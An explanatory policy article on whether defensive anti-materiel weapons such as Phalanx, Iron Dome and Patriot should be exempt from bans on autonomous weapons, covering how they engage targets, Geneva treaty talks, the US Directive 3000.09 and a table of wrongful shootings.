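# Exempting defensive anti-materiel systems from bans on autonomous weapons

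## What are defensive anti-materiel systems, and how much do they decide for themselves?

Warships, military bases and some cities rely on weapons that can detect an incoming missile, rocket or drone and shoot it down without a person approving each shot. Some governments and scholars want to exempt these systems from any ban on autonomous weapons because they fire at objects, not people. Others would allow them under binding limits, or doubt that the words "defensive" and "anti-materiel" can be the basis for a legal distinction.

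Automatic air defence is much older than the dispute over autonomous weapons. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first such system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The principle has hardly changed since. A radar finds and follows the incoming object, and a computer calculates whether and when to shoot. Navies took a sudden interest in October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles. Until then, fleets had prepared for attacks by crewed aircraft and had no real defence against a small, fast, low-flying missile, according to a 2009 article on the naval reference site NavWeaps. The US Navy's eventual answer was Phalanx, which entered service in 1980 and is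 the best-known close-in weapon system, meaning a short-range gun or missile system that serves as the last defence when those further out have failed.

Phalanx is an autonomous weapon by most current definitions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2026 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has activated it. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and a landmine meets it. The weapon is triggered by a target profile, a generalised sensor pattern such as the speed, heading, shape or radar signature of a type of object. The person who activates the weapon therefore knows what kind of object it should hit, but not which one, or exactly when or where. According to *Target Selection by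 Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), operators usually define the profile, and the machine compares its sensor data with that profile.

An anti-materiel weapon targets objects such as missiles, drones, vehicles or ships, whether or not people are inside, so a gun that automatically shoots down a crewed aircraft is still anti-materiel. Anti-personnel weapons are those designed or used to target people directly. An anti-materiel system is defensive when it is used to stop an attack on a ship, vehicle, base or area. In human-supervised operation, the system fires on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. Military writers call this having a human "on the loop". With a human "in the loop", the system doesn't fire until a person chooses or approves the target. The US Defense Department's definitions, reproduced in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz,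 2015), expressly count human-supervised weapons as autonomous.

Governments have debated these questions mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the treaty in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its five protocols each cover one category, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts has negotiated texts on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2023 the member states told the group to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without settling whether it would be binding (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Under consensus, a single objecting state can block a text. The experts agreed on a set of elements in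 September 2026, but in November the treaty's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

### One Phalanx engagement

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with two radars and a computer on the same mount. According to NavWeaps, the search radar turns ninety times a minute and detects an object at about ten nautical miles, at which point the software begins tracking it. The software then tests whether the object is coming closer, whether its heading and speed would allow it to hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum.

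If an object passes, the software classifies it as a threat and ranks it against any others, processing up to six at a time. The second radar locks on at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two miles, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds, and the computer keeps adjusting the gun to bring the two together, a method called closed-loop spotting. The gun fires until the radar data indicate a kill, which means that the target has either disappeared, because it exploded or hit the sea, or abruptly changed speed and direction as its airframe broke up. The gun then turns to the next threat, or stops firing while the search continues.

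A missile flying at about 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the ten nautical miles in roughly a minute and the last two in about twelve seconds. It crosses the maximum effective range of the standard rounds, about 1,500 metres, in about five seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes such weapons as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

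The three tests also establish only where an object is going and how fast, not what it is. Many longer-range air defences check an approaching aircraft for a coded reply that marks it as friendly. Phalanx does not recognise that reply, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong course at the wrong speed can fit the profile as well as a missile does.

Much therefore depends on what the crew does beforehand. Sailors load the magazine, choose the mode and can adjust the speed limits by hand. In automatic mode the gun runs the whole sequence without further input, and in standby it does not engage. The crew can also fire it under manual control. The main control panel is in the combat information centre, where the crew directs the ship in combat. At an expert meeting that the Red Cross convened in 2016, a speaker described further safeguards on the US Army's land-based version of Phalanx, C-RAM (for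 "counter-rocket, artillery and mortar"). Its command computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and calculates zones in which the gun may fire, and rounds that miss destroy themselves. According to the record of that meeting, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the speaker also insisted that the decision to attack stays with the commander, who chooses when to activate the system and can shut it off at any time.

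The systems also differ in what they target. According to SIPRI, C-RAM engages only incoming projectiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, the shipboard gun handles anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft automatically, from detection to kill assessment, and the current version can also counter small fast boats, helicopters and drones.

Scharre and Horowitz concede that supervisors with the power to stop the gun may be too late to prevent a first wrong engagement, but they can prevent the next one and, because they are on the same ship or base, can physically disable the machine. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took a harsher view in 2013, arguing that when a machine acts faster than its supervisor can follow, the human is in practice out of the loop. Participants at the ICRC meeting raised the same worry about C-RAM, and a speaker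 answered that the system runs only for limited periods. This shortens the time in which a mistake can happen but doesn't give the supervisor any longer to notice one.

The crew decides what kind of object the gun will fire at, over which stretch of sea or sky, and for how long. The machine identifies which object fits and times the shot. The ICRC objects to calling even this a decision by the weapon, because it holds that a human always decides to launch the attack, at the latest when turning the system on.

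### Aegis, Iron Dome and active protection

Aegis is a combat system that links a warship's sensors and weapons, and crews can use it to attack as well as to defend. Phalanx can take data from Aegis but does not depend on it. SIPRI distinguishes two ways of firing across air defence systems in general: either the operator must approve every launch and has one or more points at which to intervene, or the system launches by itself within set parameters and the operator can abort. Aegis has modes across this range, and its fully automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, when waiting for approval could mean losing the ship. Close-in weapons are at the automatic end. SIPRI says their supervised mode is probably the standard one, but it calls this an assumption and adds that there is too little public information on rules of engagement for a detailed comparison.

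The scarcity of interceptors matters more for Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. Iron Dome protects an area, such as a city or a stretch of border, rather than a single point, so it predicts where each rocket will land and uses that prediction to evaluate whether an interceptor is worth launching. It can let a rocket fall if it is heading for open ground.

Sources disagree about who authorises an Iron Dome launch. According to SIPRI, Iron Dome is like Patriot, the American long-range missile defence system, in that it fires either with operator approval or automatically under supervision, depending on the nature and imminence of the threat. A speaker at the 2016 ICRC meeting listed Iron Dome, without that qualification, among weapons with autonomy in detecting, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Participants then disagreed about whether to call the systems "highly automated",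 "semi-autonomous" or "autonomous". SIPRI's account seems safer, because a system can have an automatic mode that its crews don't always use, but neither source establishes how Israeli crews work in practice.

If a soldier must approve every interception, Iron Dome probably belongs with what the US Defense Department calls semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected. It would then need no exemption from a ban on autonomous weapons. If crews let it fire by itself during a heavy barrage, it is an autonomous weapon for as long as the barrage lasts. The classification also depends on how the ban defines autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the chair of the Geneva expert group proposed to cover weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator, as Sari quotes the text. Read literally, "can" would cover a system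 whose crews hardly ever switch on its automatic mode.

Active protection systems defend tanks much as Phalanx defends ships. A radar or other sensor detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile, and the system launches a countermeasure, such as the burst of small metal balls fired by Israel's Trophy. There is so little time to respond that all 17 models in the SIPRI survey run the whole sequence without human authorisation, and the crew can only switch the system on or off.

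### How common they are, and how armed forces use them

SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems in 2017, and 63 of those countries had deployed more than one type. Two years earlier, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 nations that used or were developing defensive systems with a human-supervised autonomous mode. The totals probably differ because they measure different things. SIPRI's count includes "semi-automatic" systems, and its oldest entry still in use is a Soviet missile system from 1957. According to Sari, more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted Phalanx. Active protection systems were rarer, and SIPRI found ten countries using them.

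People who study these weapons closely disagree about whether to call them autonomous. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), which introduces a study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts of 28 air defence systems, repeats the figure of 89 but calls the systems "not completely autonomous" because a human operator remains in control. Under the American definition, an operator's control would not by itself stop them from counting as autonomous weapons.

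According to the ICRC, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons typically only against military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in character, such as missiles, military radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers and similar measures keep civilians away. Many are fixed in place. Human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Landmines are the main exception to these practices, and the ICRC treats their humanitarian record as a warning.

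Phalanx on the open sea fits this description well, except that the ship moves. PAX, a peace organisation that campaigns on the issue, wrote in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper had raised "far fewer legal and ethical" concerns. Active protection systems fit it less well, since tanks also fight in towns and many of the systems use explosive rounds, which SIPRI considers a high risk to bystanders. The ICRC also says its description reflects current systems and may not remain accurate. It names three developments that could weaken the existing limits: swarms, the use of AI in targeting, and "offensive" autonomous weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

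### Three forms an exemption can take

Proposals to spare these systems can look alike and still have quite different legal effects.

Exclusion by definition keeps a system outside the legal meaning of "autonomous weapon", so none of the instrument's rules apply to it. Scharre and Horowitz lean towards this approach, arguing that a definition that captures "wide swathes of existing weapons" is almost certainly wrong. A participant at the ICRC meeting reasoned instead that anti-materiel weapons are not "lethal" and so are not the kind of weapon the Geneva talks are about. If Phalanx were excluded this way, only the general law of armed conflict would govern it, as it does today.

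A limited prohibition counts Phalanx as an autonomous weapon but bans only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC proposes a prohibition of this kind, which would ban anti-personnel systems and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict all others. Phalanx would stay legal, but navies would have to use it under effective human supervision and within limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians.

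A listed exception to a general ban permits specific uses, such as intercepting incoming missiles with human-supervised weapons. Phalanx would be legal only for the listed uses, so if the exception covered only missiles, a crew could not legally leave the gun in automatic mode against small boats.

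## Why do supporters want these systems left out of a ban?

Supporters give five main reasons: the weapons must fire faster than people can decide, they target objects, they operate in narrow settings, they save lives, and states that depend on them would not sign a treaty banning them. Together these reasons make a good case against a flat ban, but each is a weaker argument for exempting the weapons from binding rules altogether.

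### Speed

Scharre and Horowitz explain the spread of supervised automatic defences by a lack of time: in a short-warning attack, a person could not respond before the engagement was over. An illustrative calculation shows how little time a ship may have. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it clears the horizon. If the missile flies 5 metres above the sea and the ship's radar stands 20 metres up, the radar can first see it at a distance of

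$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{5}) \approx 28 \text{ km}$$

The heights are in metres, and the constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere.

| Missile speed | Time from horizon to ship | Time for the last 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 92 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 900 m/s (more than twice the speed of sound) | 31 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

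These are best cases, because they assume that the radar detects the missile the moment it appears. If several missiles came at once, an officer who needed ten seconds to approve each shot could approve only three in 31 seconds, and each interceptor would still need time to reach its target. A treaty that required human approval for every shot would leave the ship badly exposed to a salvo of fast missiles.

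But a captain can make some decisions hours before those 31 seconds, when the ship enters waters within range of hostile missiles. These include whether to switch the gun to automatic, which directions it may fire in and what speeds should trigger it. A law requiring such limits wouldn't slow the crew down during the attack. The need for speed therefore justifies supervised automatic fire within limits set beforehand, but not an exemption.

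The need for speed, taken alone, would also justify automating an attacker's weapons. An attacker could argue that its drones must fire automatically because the defender's guns do, and each side's automation would then leave the other less time to react. Supporters can reply that a defender, unlike an attacker, doesn't choose when the fight begins. That is a fair reply, but the case for an exemption then depends on whether a system is defensive rather than on speed.

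### An object, not a person

Many opponents of autonomous weapons, including Christof Heyns at the UN in 2013, have argued that it violates human dignity for a machine to kill someone when no person has weighed that particular death. This objection does not apply to shooting down a rocket. A rocket also cannot surrender, be wounded or be a civilian, so a machine can shoot it down without making the judgements that critics expect machines to get wrong. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons cannot read the subtle clues that reveal what people intend, but a defender only needs to know a rocket's path.

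Weapons that target only objects can still harm people. Some targets have crews, and falling bullets and fragments can hit people on the ground. If a drone is heading for an empty warehouse, for example, the gun might hit it above a crowded market. The law of armed conflict requires whoever uses the gun to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, but the gun's target profile contains no information about the market.

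A commander can do the weighing in advance by blocking fire over the market, much as C-RAM's computer calculates zones in which the gun may shoot. This is a good answer as long as someone sets the zones, which is a reason to make setting them a duty. Accountability also remains a problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), supporters of a ban worry that nobody would answer for what an autonomous weapon does, and this worry applies just as much when a gun aimed at a rocket kills a bystander. The argument that these systems target objects is a strong reason to keep Phalanx out of a ban on anti-personnel weapons, but a much weaker reason not to regulate it.

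### Known targets in a small area

An automatic gun on a ship works under far narrower conditions than a drone that searches a city for fighters. Few things at sea resemble a low-flying missile, the gun reaches only a few kilometres, and the engagement is usually over in about a minute. A commander can therefore predict fairly well what will happen after switching it on. The US Defense Department appears to rely on this reasoning when it limits one of its exemptions to "local defense".

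But these limits come mostly from where and how crews use the weapon, and crews can use it elsewhere. The same gun on a ship in a busy harbour has ferries, helicopters and airliners around it.

Drones have also made the targets harder to recognise. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases and says some of the flights have raised fears of foreign surveillance. A small drone near a base fence might belong to a spy or a hobbyist, and its speed and heading may not show which.

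An enemy can also exploit a fixed profile. The Congressional Research Service cites Paul Scharre's warning that autonomous weapons could fail through hacking, "enemy behavioral manipulation", software errors or unexpected interactions with their surroundings. An opponent who learned what triggers a gun could send cheap decoys to use up its ammunition, or try to draw its fire towards something else.

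Supporters could answer most of the objection by limiting the exemption to short engagements, in a defined area, against a defined class of target. But the exemption would then be very close to the regulation that its critics propose.

### Lives saved

The United States has argued since 2018 that automated targeting can reduce harm to civilians. Missile defence is probably the best example, since a successful interception keeps an explosive from reaching the people it was fired at. US officials told CNN that in January 2024 the crew of the American destroyer Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

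Iron Dome has the longest record. The Israeli military reports that it had a success rate of about 85 percent in the Gaza conflict of November 2012, about 90 percent in 2014 and 95.6 percent in May 2023, when Israel also used the longer-range David's Sling. These percentages count only the rockets that the defenders tried to stop. In May 2023, armed groups in Gaza launched about 1,470 rockets, and Israel intercepted about 440. Many of the others fell short or were heading for open ground.

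Israel reported stopping 99 percent of the more than 300 drones and missiles Iran launched in April 2024, and about 86 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles in June 2025. These figures don't measure Iron Dome alone either, because longer-range systems such as Arrow handled most of the ballistic missiles, and in 2024 American, British and other allied forces shot down many of the drones.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputes the early figures. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2014, he argued that an interceptor must meet a rocket nearly head-on to have a good chance of destroying its warhead. From 2012 videos of the interceptors' smoke trails, he concluded that most had approached from the side or from behind, and he put the true success rate at 5 percent or lower. He credited sirens and shelters with keeping casualties down. One weakness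 in his evidence is that the videos rarely show the rocket, so the viewer has to infer the angle at which the two met.

Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, avoided that problem by working from casualties and property damage. In the *Journal of Global Security Studies* in 2018, he estimated that Iron Dome stopped 59 to 75 percent of threatening rockets in 2014, but less than 32 percent in 2012. By his estimate, the 2014 interceptions prevented three to six deaths and 120 to 250 injuries. His results suggest that the system worked far better than Postol believed, at least by 2014, but not as well as the military reported. They also suggest that shelters prevented many of the casualties that people credit interceptors with preventing. Interceptors could save many more lives in an attack with heavier warheads, or on a town with fewer shelters.

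A successful interception can hurt people too. Iran's attack in April 2024 seriously injured only one person in Israel, a seven-year-old girl from a Bedouin community in the Negev desert, who was hit by falling fragments after an interception. Israel's civil defence authority has long told people to stay under cover for about ten minutes after a siren, partly for this reason. Falling debris is rarely a good reason to let a rocket hit a city, but it matters where defenders place their batteries and over whose homes they intercept.

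Israel's record of interceptions shows that missile defence is worth having, but not that it must fire without human approval to work. Soldiers may have approved most of the launches, and a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect a defence operated that way. The case for an exemption is stronger for Phalanx and for the systems that protect tanks, because their crews usually have no time to approve each shot.

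### Getting states to sign

Supporters argue that a treaty would achieve little without the main military powers, and that those powers will not give up the weapons that protect their ships and bases. Scharre and Horowitz's warning against overly broad definitions supports this argument. The Congressional Research Service lists eleven states that oppose a pre-emptive ban, including the United States, Russia, Israel, India, France and the United Kingdom. Several of them rely heavily on automatic air defence.

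Critics answer that a treaty requiring supervision and limits on use would not take these weapons away either. New Zealand supports a ban, according to the same list, but its frigates carry Phalanx, so it evidently does not expect a treaty to disarm them. The Congressional Research Service calls the ban under discussion "preemptive" because, in its account, the Geneva talks do not cover existing weapons.

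Supporters of an exemption could reply that terms such as "effective supervision" are open to dispute. A government might fear that a court or a rival would argue that nobody can effectively supervise a gun with two seconds to fire. The worry is reasonable, but a clause stating that supervised automatic fire against incoming missiles is lawful would address it with fewer drawbacks than excluding the whole system from the ban.

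An exemption might remove one objection to a treaty, but it's also doubtful that it would win over the states that now object, including those that matter most. The reasons the Congressional Research Service reports from them are about other things: weapons that can operate when an enemy jams communications, swarms that can overwhelm defences, more accurate strikes and the freedom to pursue civilian research. A government that wants autonomous swarms for attack would still want them even if a treaty exempted Phalanx.

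### A working exemption: Directive 3000.09

The United States already has a written exemption of this kind in its internal rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for the American military to develop and use autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Its strictest requirement is a senior review. Three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, the reviewers check whether the design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target.

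Supervised defences against materiel targets can skip this review in two situations:

- **Places and vehicles with people in them.** The weapon must provide "local defense" of a staffed installation or a crewed platform, such as a ship, against attacks that are "time-critical" or that aim to overwhelm the defences by sheer numbers. It may be part of a network and stand some distance from the base it protects.
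- **Uncrewed vehicles and vessels.** The weapon must defend a remotely piloted or autonomous craft on operations. The text does not require the attack to be time-critical or the defence to be local.

In both cases, operators must be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Separate provisions exempt semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

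The part on uncrewed craft is hard to justify with the arguments above. These craft have nobody on board to protect, and the text does not require that the attack be too fast for a human to approve the response. The original 2012 directive covered only staffed installations and crewed platforms, and the exemption expanded to uncrewed craft about ten years later.

Weapons exempt from the senior review still have to meet most of the directive's other requirements. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. It must stop or prompt for further input if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. Lawyers must review it, and the armed services must train its operators and monitor it for changes that require new tests. Before development and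 again before use, officials should also record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption.

Commanders also may not use or modify an exempt weapon for purposes outside the exemption without specific approval. This matters to the treaty debate because it ties the exemption to the weapon's intended use rather than to the machine itself. A gun that a ship carries for defence would need the senior review before it could seek out targets on its own. The directive still treats these defences as autonomous weapons, so the exemption is closer to a listed exception than to a definition that leaves them out, and it lifts only one layer of approval.

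This makes the directive a better model for critics of a blanket exemption than its origin might suggest. But it is weaker than a treaty because the department applies the rules to itself and can rewrite them, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Outsiders also find it hard to check how the rules work because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has asked for more information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the department must report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and must notify Congress of any waiver.

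### Did the directive change in 2026?

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced the 2023 text of the directive. Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that a Pentagon memo on AI from that January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The memo doesn't seem to have amended the directive itself. Later in March, the Congressional Research Service still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update and described the requirement as in force.

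In June, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste in a letter that DefenseScoop obtained. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might deliberately trigger such incidents by manipulating weapons fielded too quickly. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The law requires the department to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but there is no clear public sign that it met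 the September deadline, and the exemption's wording may have changed by now.

Congress may also make parts of the policy harder to rewrite. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would put the directive's review process into law. Covered weapons would have to let operators intervene and take manual control, and record how they selected targets. The department would have to keep a register of failures and near misses, which would give Congress better evidence about how automatic weapons behave in service.

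The Pentagon is trying to approve counter-drone weapons faster. In a memo dated 5 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use them as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reports. The weapons still need legal reviews, which go to the department's general counsel. An official who wants more time to examine a weapon now has to explain the delay, but the memo, as Vincent describes it, doesn't require a similar record of the risks of approving one too soon.

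## Do "defensive" and "anti-materiel" mark a reliable line?

An exemption has to make clear to a ship's captain which uses of a weapon it covers. The word "anti-materiel" helps by separating a gun that fires at missiles from one that fires at soldiers, but many anti-materiel weapons still kill people. "Defensive" is less useful because it describes how a crew is using a weapon at the time, which can change.

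### Objects with people inside

Rockets, fighter aircraft and warships all count as materiel. A rocket has nobody aboard, but a fighter aircraft has one or two people in it and a warship may have hundreds, so a weapon that destroys the aircraft or the ship will probably kill some of them.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) concluded that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It added that they might even limit anti-materiel ones, depending on how much destroying the target would endanger human life. A note in the ICRC's 2021 position paper quotes a study that extends these concerns to "inhabited military targets, such as military aircraft, vehicles and buildings".

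Supporters have a good legal argument that an enemy warship is a lawful target whether or not sailors are aboard, and gunners have long aimed at ships rather than at the individuals in them. It is also easier to identify a warship with sensors than to determine whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer. Anti-materiel weapons are therefore less likely to attack the wrong target. But the objection that being killed by a machine's decision violates human dignity applies to pilots and tank crews as much as to infantry, so anyone who accepts it can't consistently exempt weapons that attack crewed vehicles.

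One possible fix is to exempt only defences against uncrewed targets, such as missiles and drones. American Patriot batteries had roughly that job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, their task was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. They still shot down two allied jets, killing three people. Limiting the exemption to uncrewed targets therefore protects people only to the extent that the weapon can distinguish those targets from crewed aircraft.

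### Attack and defence

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A crew firing at an approaching aircraft must therefore take precautions, just as a crew bombing an airfield must. These include doing what they feasibly can to check that the target is military.

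Lawyers disagree about when an operator must finish that check. Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular object the weapon engages, so nobody can fully discharge it when switching the weapon on. He reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to complete the check before launch. Sari's view is awkward for a fast automatic gun, because the missile it will fire at may not have appeared on any screen when the crew activates it. In that case, the sensors must do some of the checking. Calling the weapon defensive does not remove the duty under either view.

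Both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, so an exemption would have to use "defensive" in its narrow, tactical sense, regardless of who started the war. This is workable for short-range weapons. A ship's gun with a range of two kilometres can hardly fire at anything in the air that isn't already close to the ship. But a missile with a range of a hundred kilometres can also hit an enemy aircraft that is patrolling or flying home.

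Tactical defence can also support an offensive. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries protected the army invading Iraq. When the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024, it was escorting an aircraft carrier whose strike group had launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. An attacker with good defences can take more risks, so an exemption for defensive weapons would help attackers too. That is a poor reason to ban these weapons, because the sailors they defend still have a claim to protection.

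### The same weapon in another role

Crews have long used defensive weapons for other purposes. In April 1988, American warships fired Standard missiles at the Iranian missile boat Joshan, although the Navy had bought the missiles mainly for air defence.

The reasons for letting Phalanx fire automatically at missiles may not apply to the small boats that its current version can also engage. Boats have people in them, and a fishing boat can move much like an attacking one. A boat travelling at 30 knots takes about 130 seconds to cover the last two kilometres, while a missile takes about seven. An operator therefore usually has time to look at the boat through the gun's infrared camera before firing. A captain who let the gun fire at boats automatically would still be defending the ship, but could not justify it by saying that people are too slow.

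Patriot's role changed more gradually. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

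Sentry guns on borders are defensive in the ordinary sense, yet their targets are people. In 2018 the ICRC noted reports that some had autonomous modes, but as far as it knew, every deployed model needed a person to authorise fire remotely. The South Korean manufacturer of one such gun, the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically and that customers had asked for safeguards, so it was the buyers' caution that kept a human in the loop.

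Automatic anti-drone turrets may be the hardest case. Phalanx's minimum speed setting rules out a person on foot, but many newer turrets find drones with cameras and image-recognition software. The Bullfrog, from the Texas company Allen Control Systems, aims an ordinary machine gun this way. Recognising people is a routine task for such software, so an army could probably make such a turret target people by changing the software or the list of permitted targets, though the modified turret would need testing to work well. An inspector looking at the turret from outside would not see the change.

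The market for anti-drone equipment is close to the market for equipment used against people. Smart Shooter, which sells aiming systems for shooting down drones, also makes a turret for crowd control. *Haaretz* reported in 2022 that the Israeli army had installed one at a checkpoint in Hebron to fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at crowds. Soldiers operate the turret remotely, so it isn't an autonomous weapon.

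Supporters can fairly argue that the law routinely deals with changes of use, and that nobody bans rifles because a soldier might shoot a prisoner. But this argument supports exempting particular modes and targets, which commanders would have to record, rather than a type of machine.

### The record of wrongful shootings

The best-known cases differ in how much the weapon did by itself.

| Date | Weapon | What it hit | Deaths | How it fired |
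|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Aegis, USS Vincennes | Iranian airliner | 290 | Captain approved the launch |
| October 1989 | Phalanx, USS El Paso | USS Iwo Jima, in an exercise | 1 | Automatically |
| February 1991 | Phalanx, USS Jarrett | USS Missouri | 0 | Automatically |
| June 1996 | Phalanx, Japanese destroyer Yugiri | American A-6 aircraft, in an exercise | 0 | After an officer's order |
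| March 2003 | Patriot | British Tornado | 2 | Crew launched |
| April 2003 | Patriot | American F/A-18 | 1 | Automatically, after an order that readied the launchers |
| December 2024 | Aegis, USS Gettysburg | American F/A-18 | 0 | Crew launched |

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft did not reply to the battery's electronic request for identification. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the crew then launched a missile in line with their rules of engagement. FlightGlobal (2004) says the battery was in "autonomous mode", but links this to its communications equipment; the term doesn't mean that the battery fired on its own. FlightGlobal also reports that the newly trained operators had less than a minute to decide and were watching up to 50 tracks.

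People therefore fired the missile, but they relied on a label the software had supplied. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria behind the label were too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also found that crews had learned to engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the inquiry found, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister reporting to Parliament, listed the aircraft's faulty identification equipment and the rules of engagement among the other causes. American investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Two men died even though the crew followed the rules, which suggests that the rules were inadequate.

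Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare and apparently didn't know that the order would cause a launch, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18 and killed its pilot. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement, a judgement that Hawley attributes to hindsight.

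These two mistakes made up 18 percent of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units counted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, according to the Defense Science Board. At that ratio, even a system that almost never misidentifies an aircraft will fire a large share of its shots at friendly aircraft.

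In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Its Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military code, and the captain approved the launch. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had distorted how the crew read the data.

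Supporters of automation can point out that the crew got it wrong despite correct data from the machine. Opponents of a broad exemption can answer that the crew believed they were defending their ship against an object, and 290 civilians died even though a human approved the attack. There is also little reason to think that a gun like Phalanx, which checks only course and speed, would reliably avoid firing on an airliner on the wrong path.

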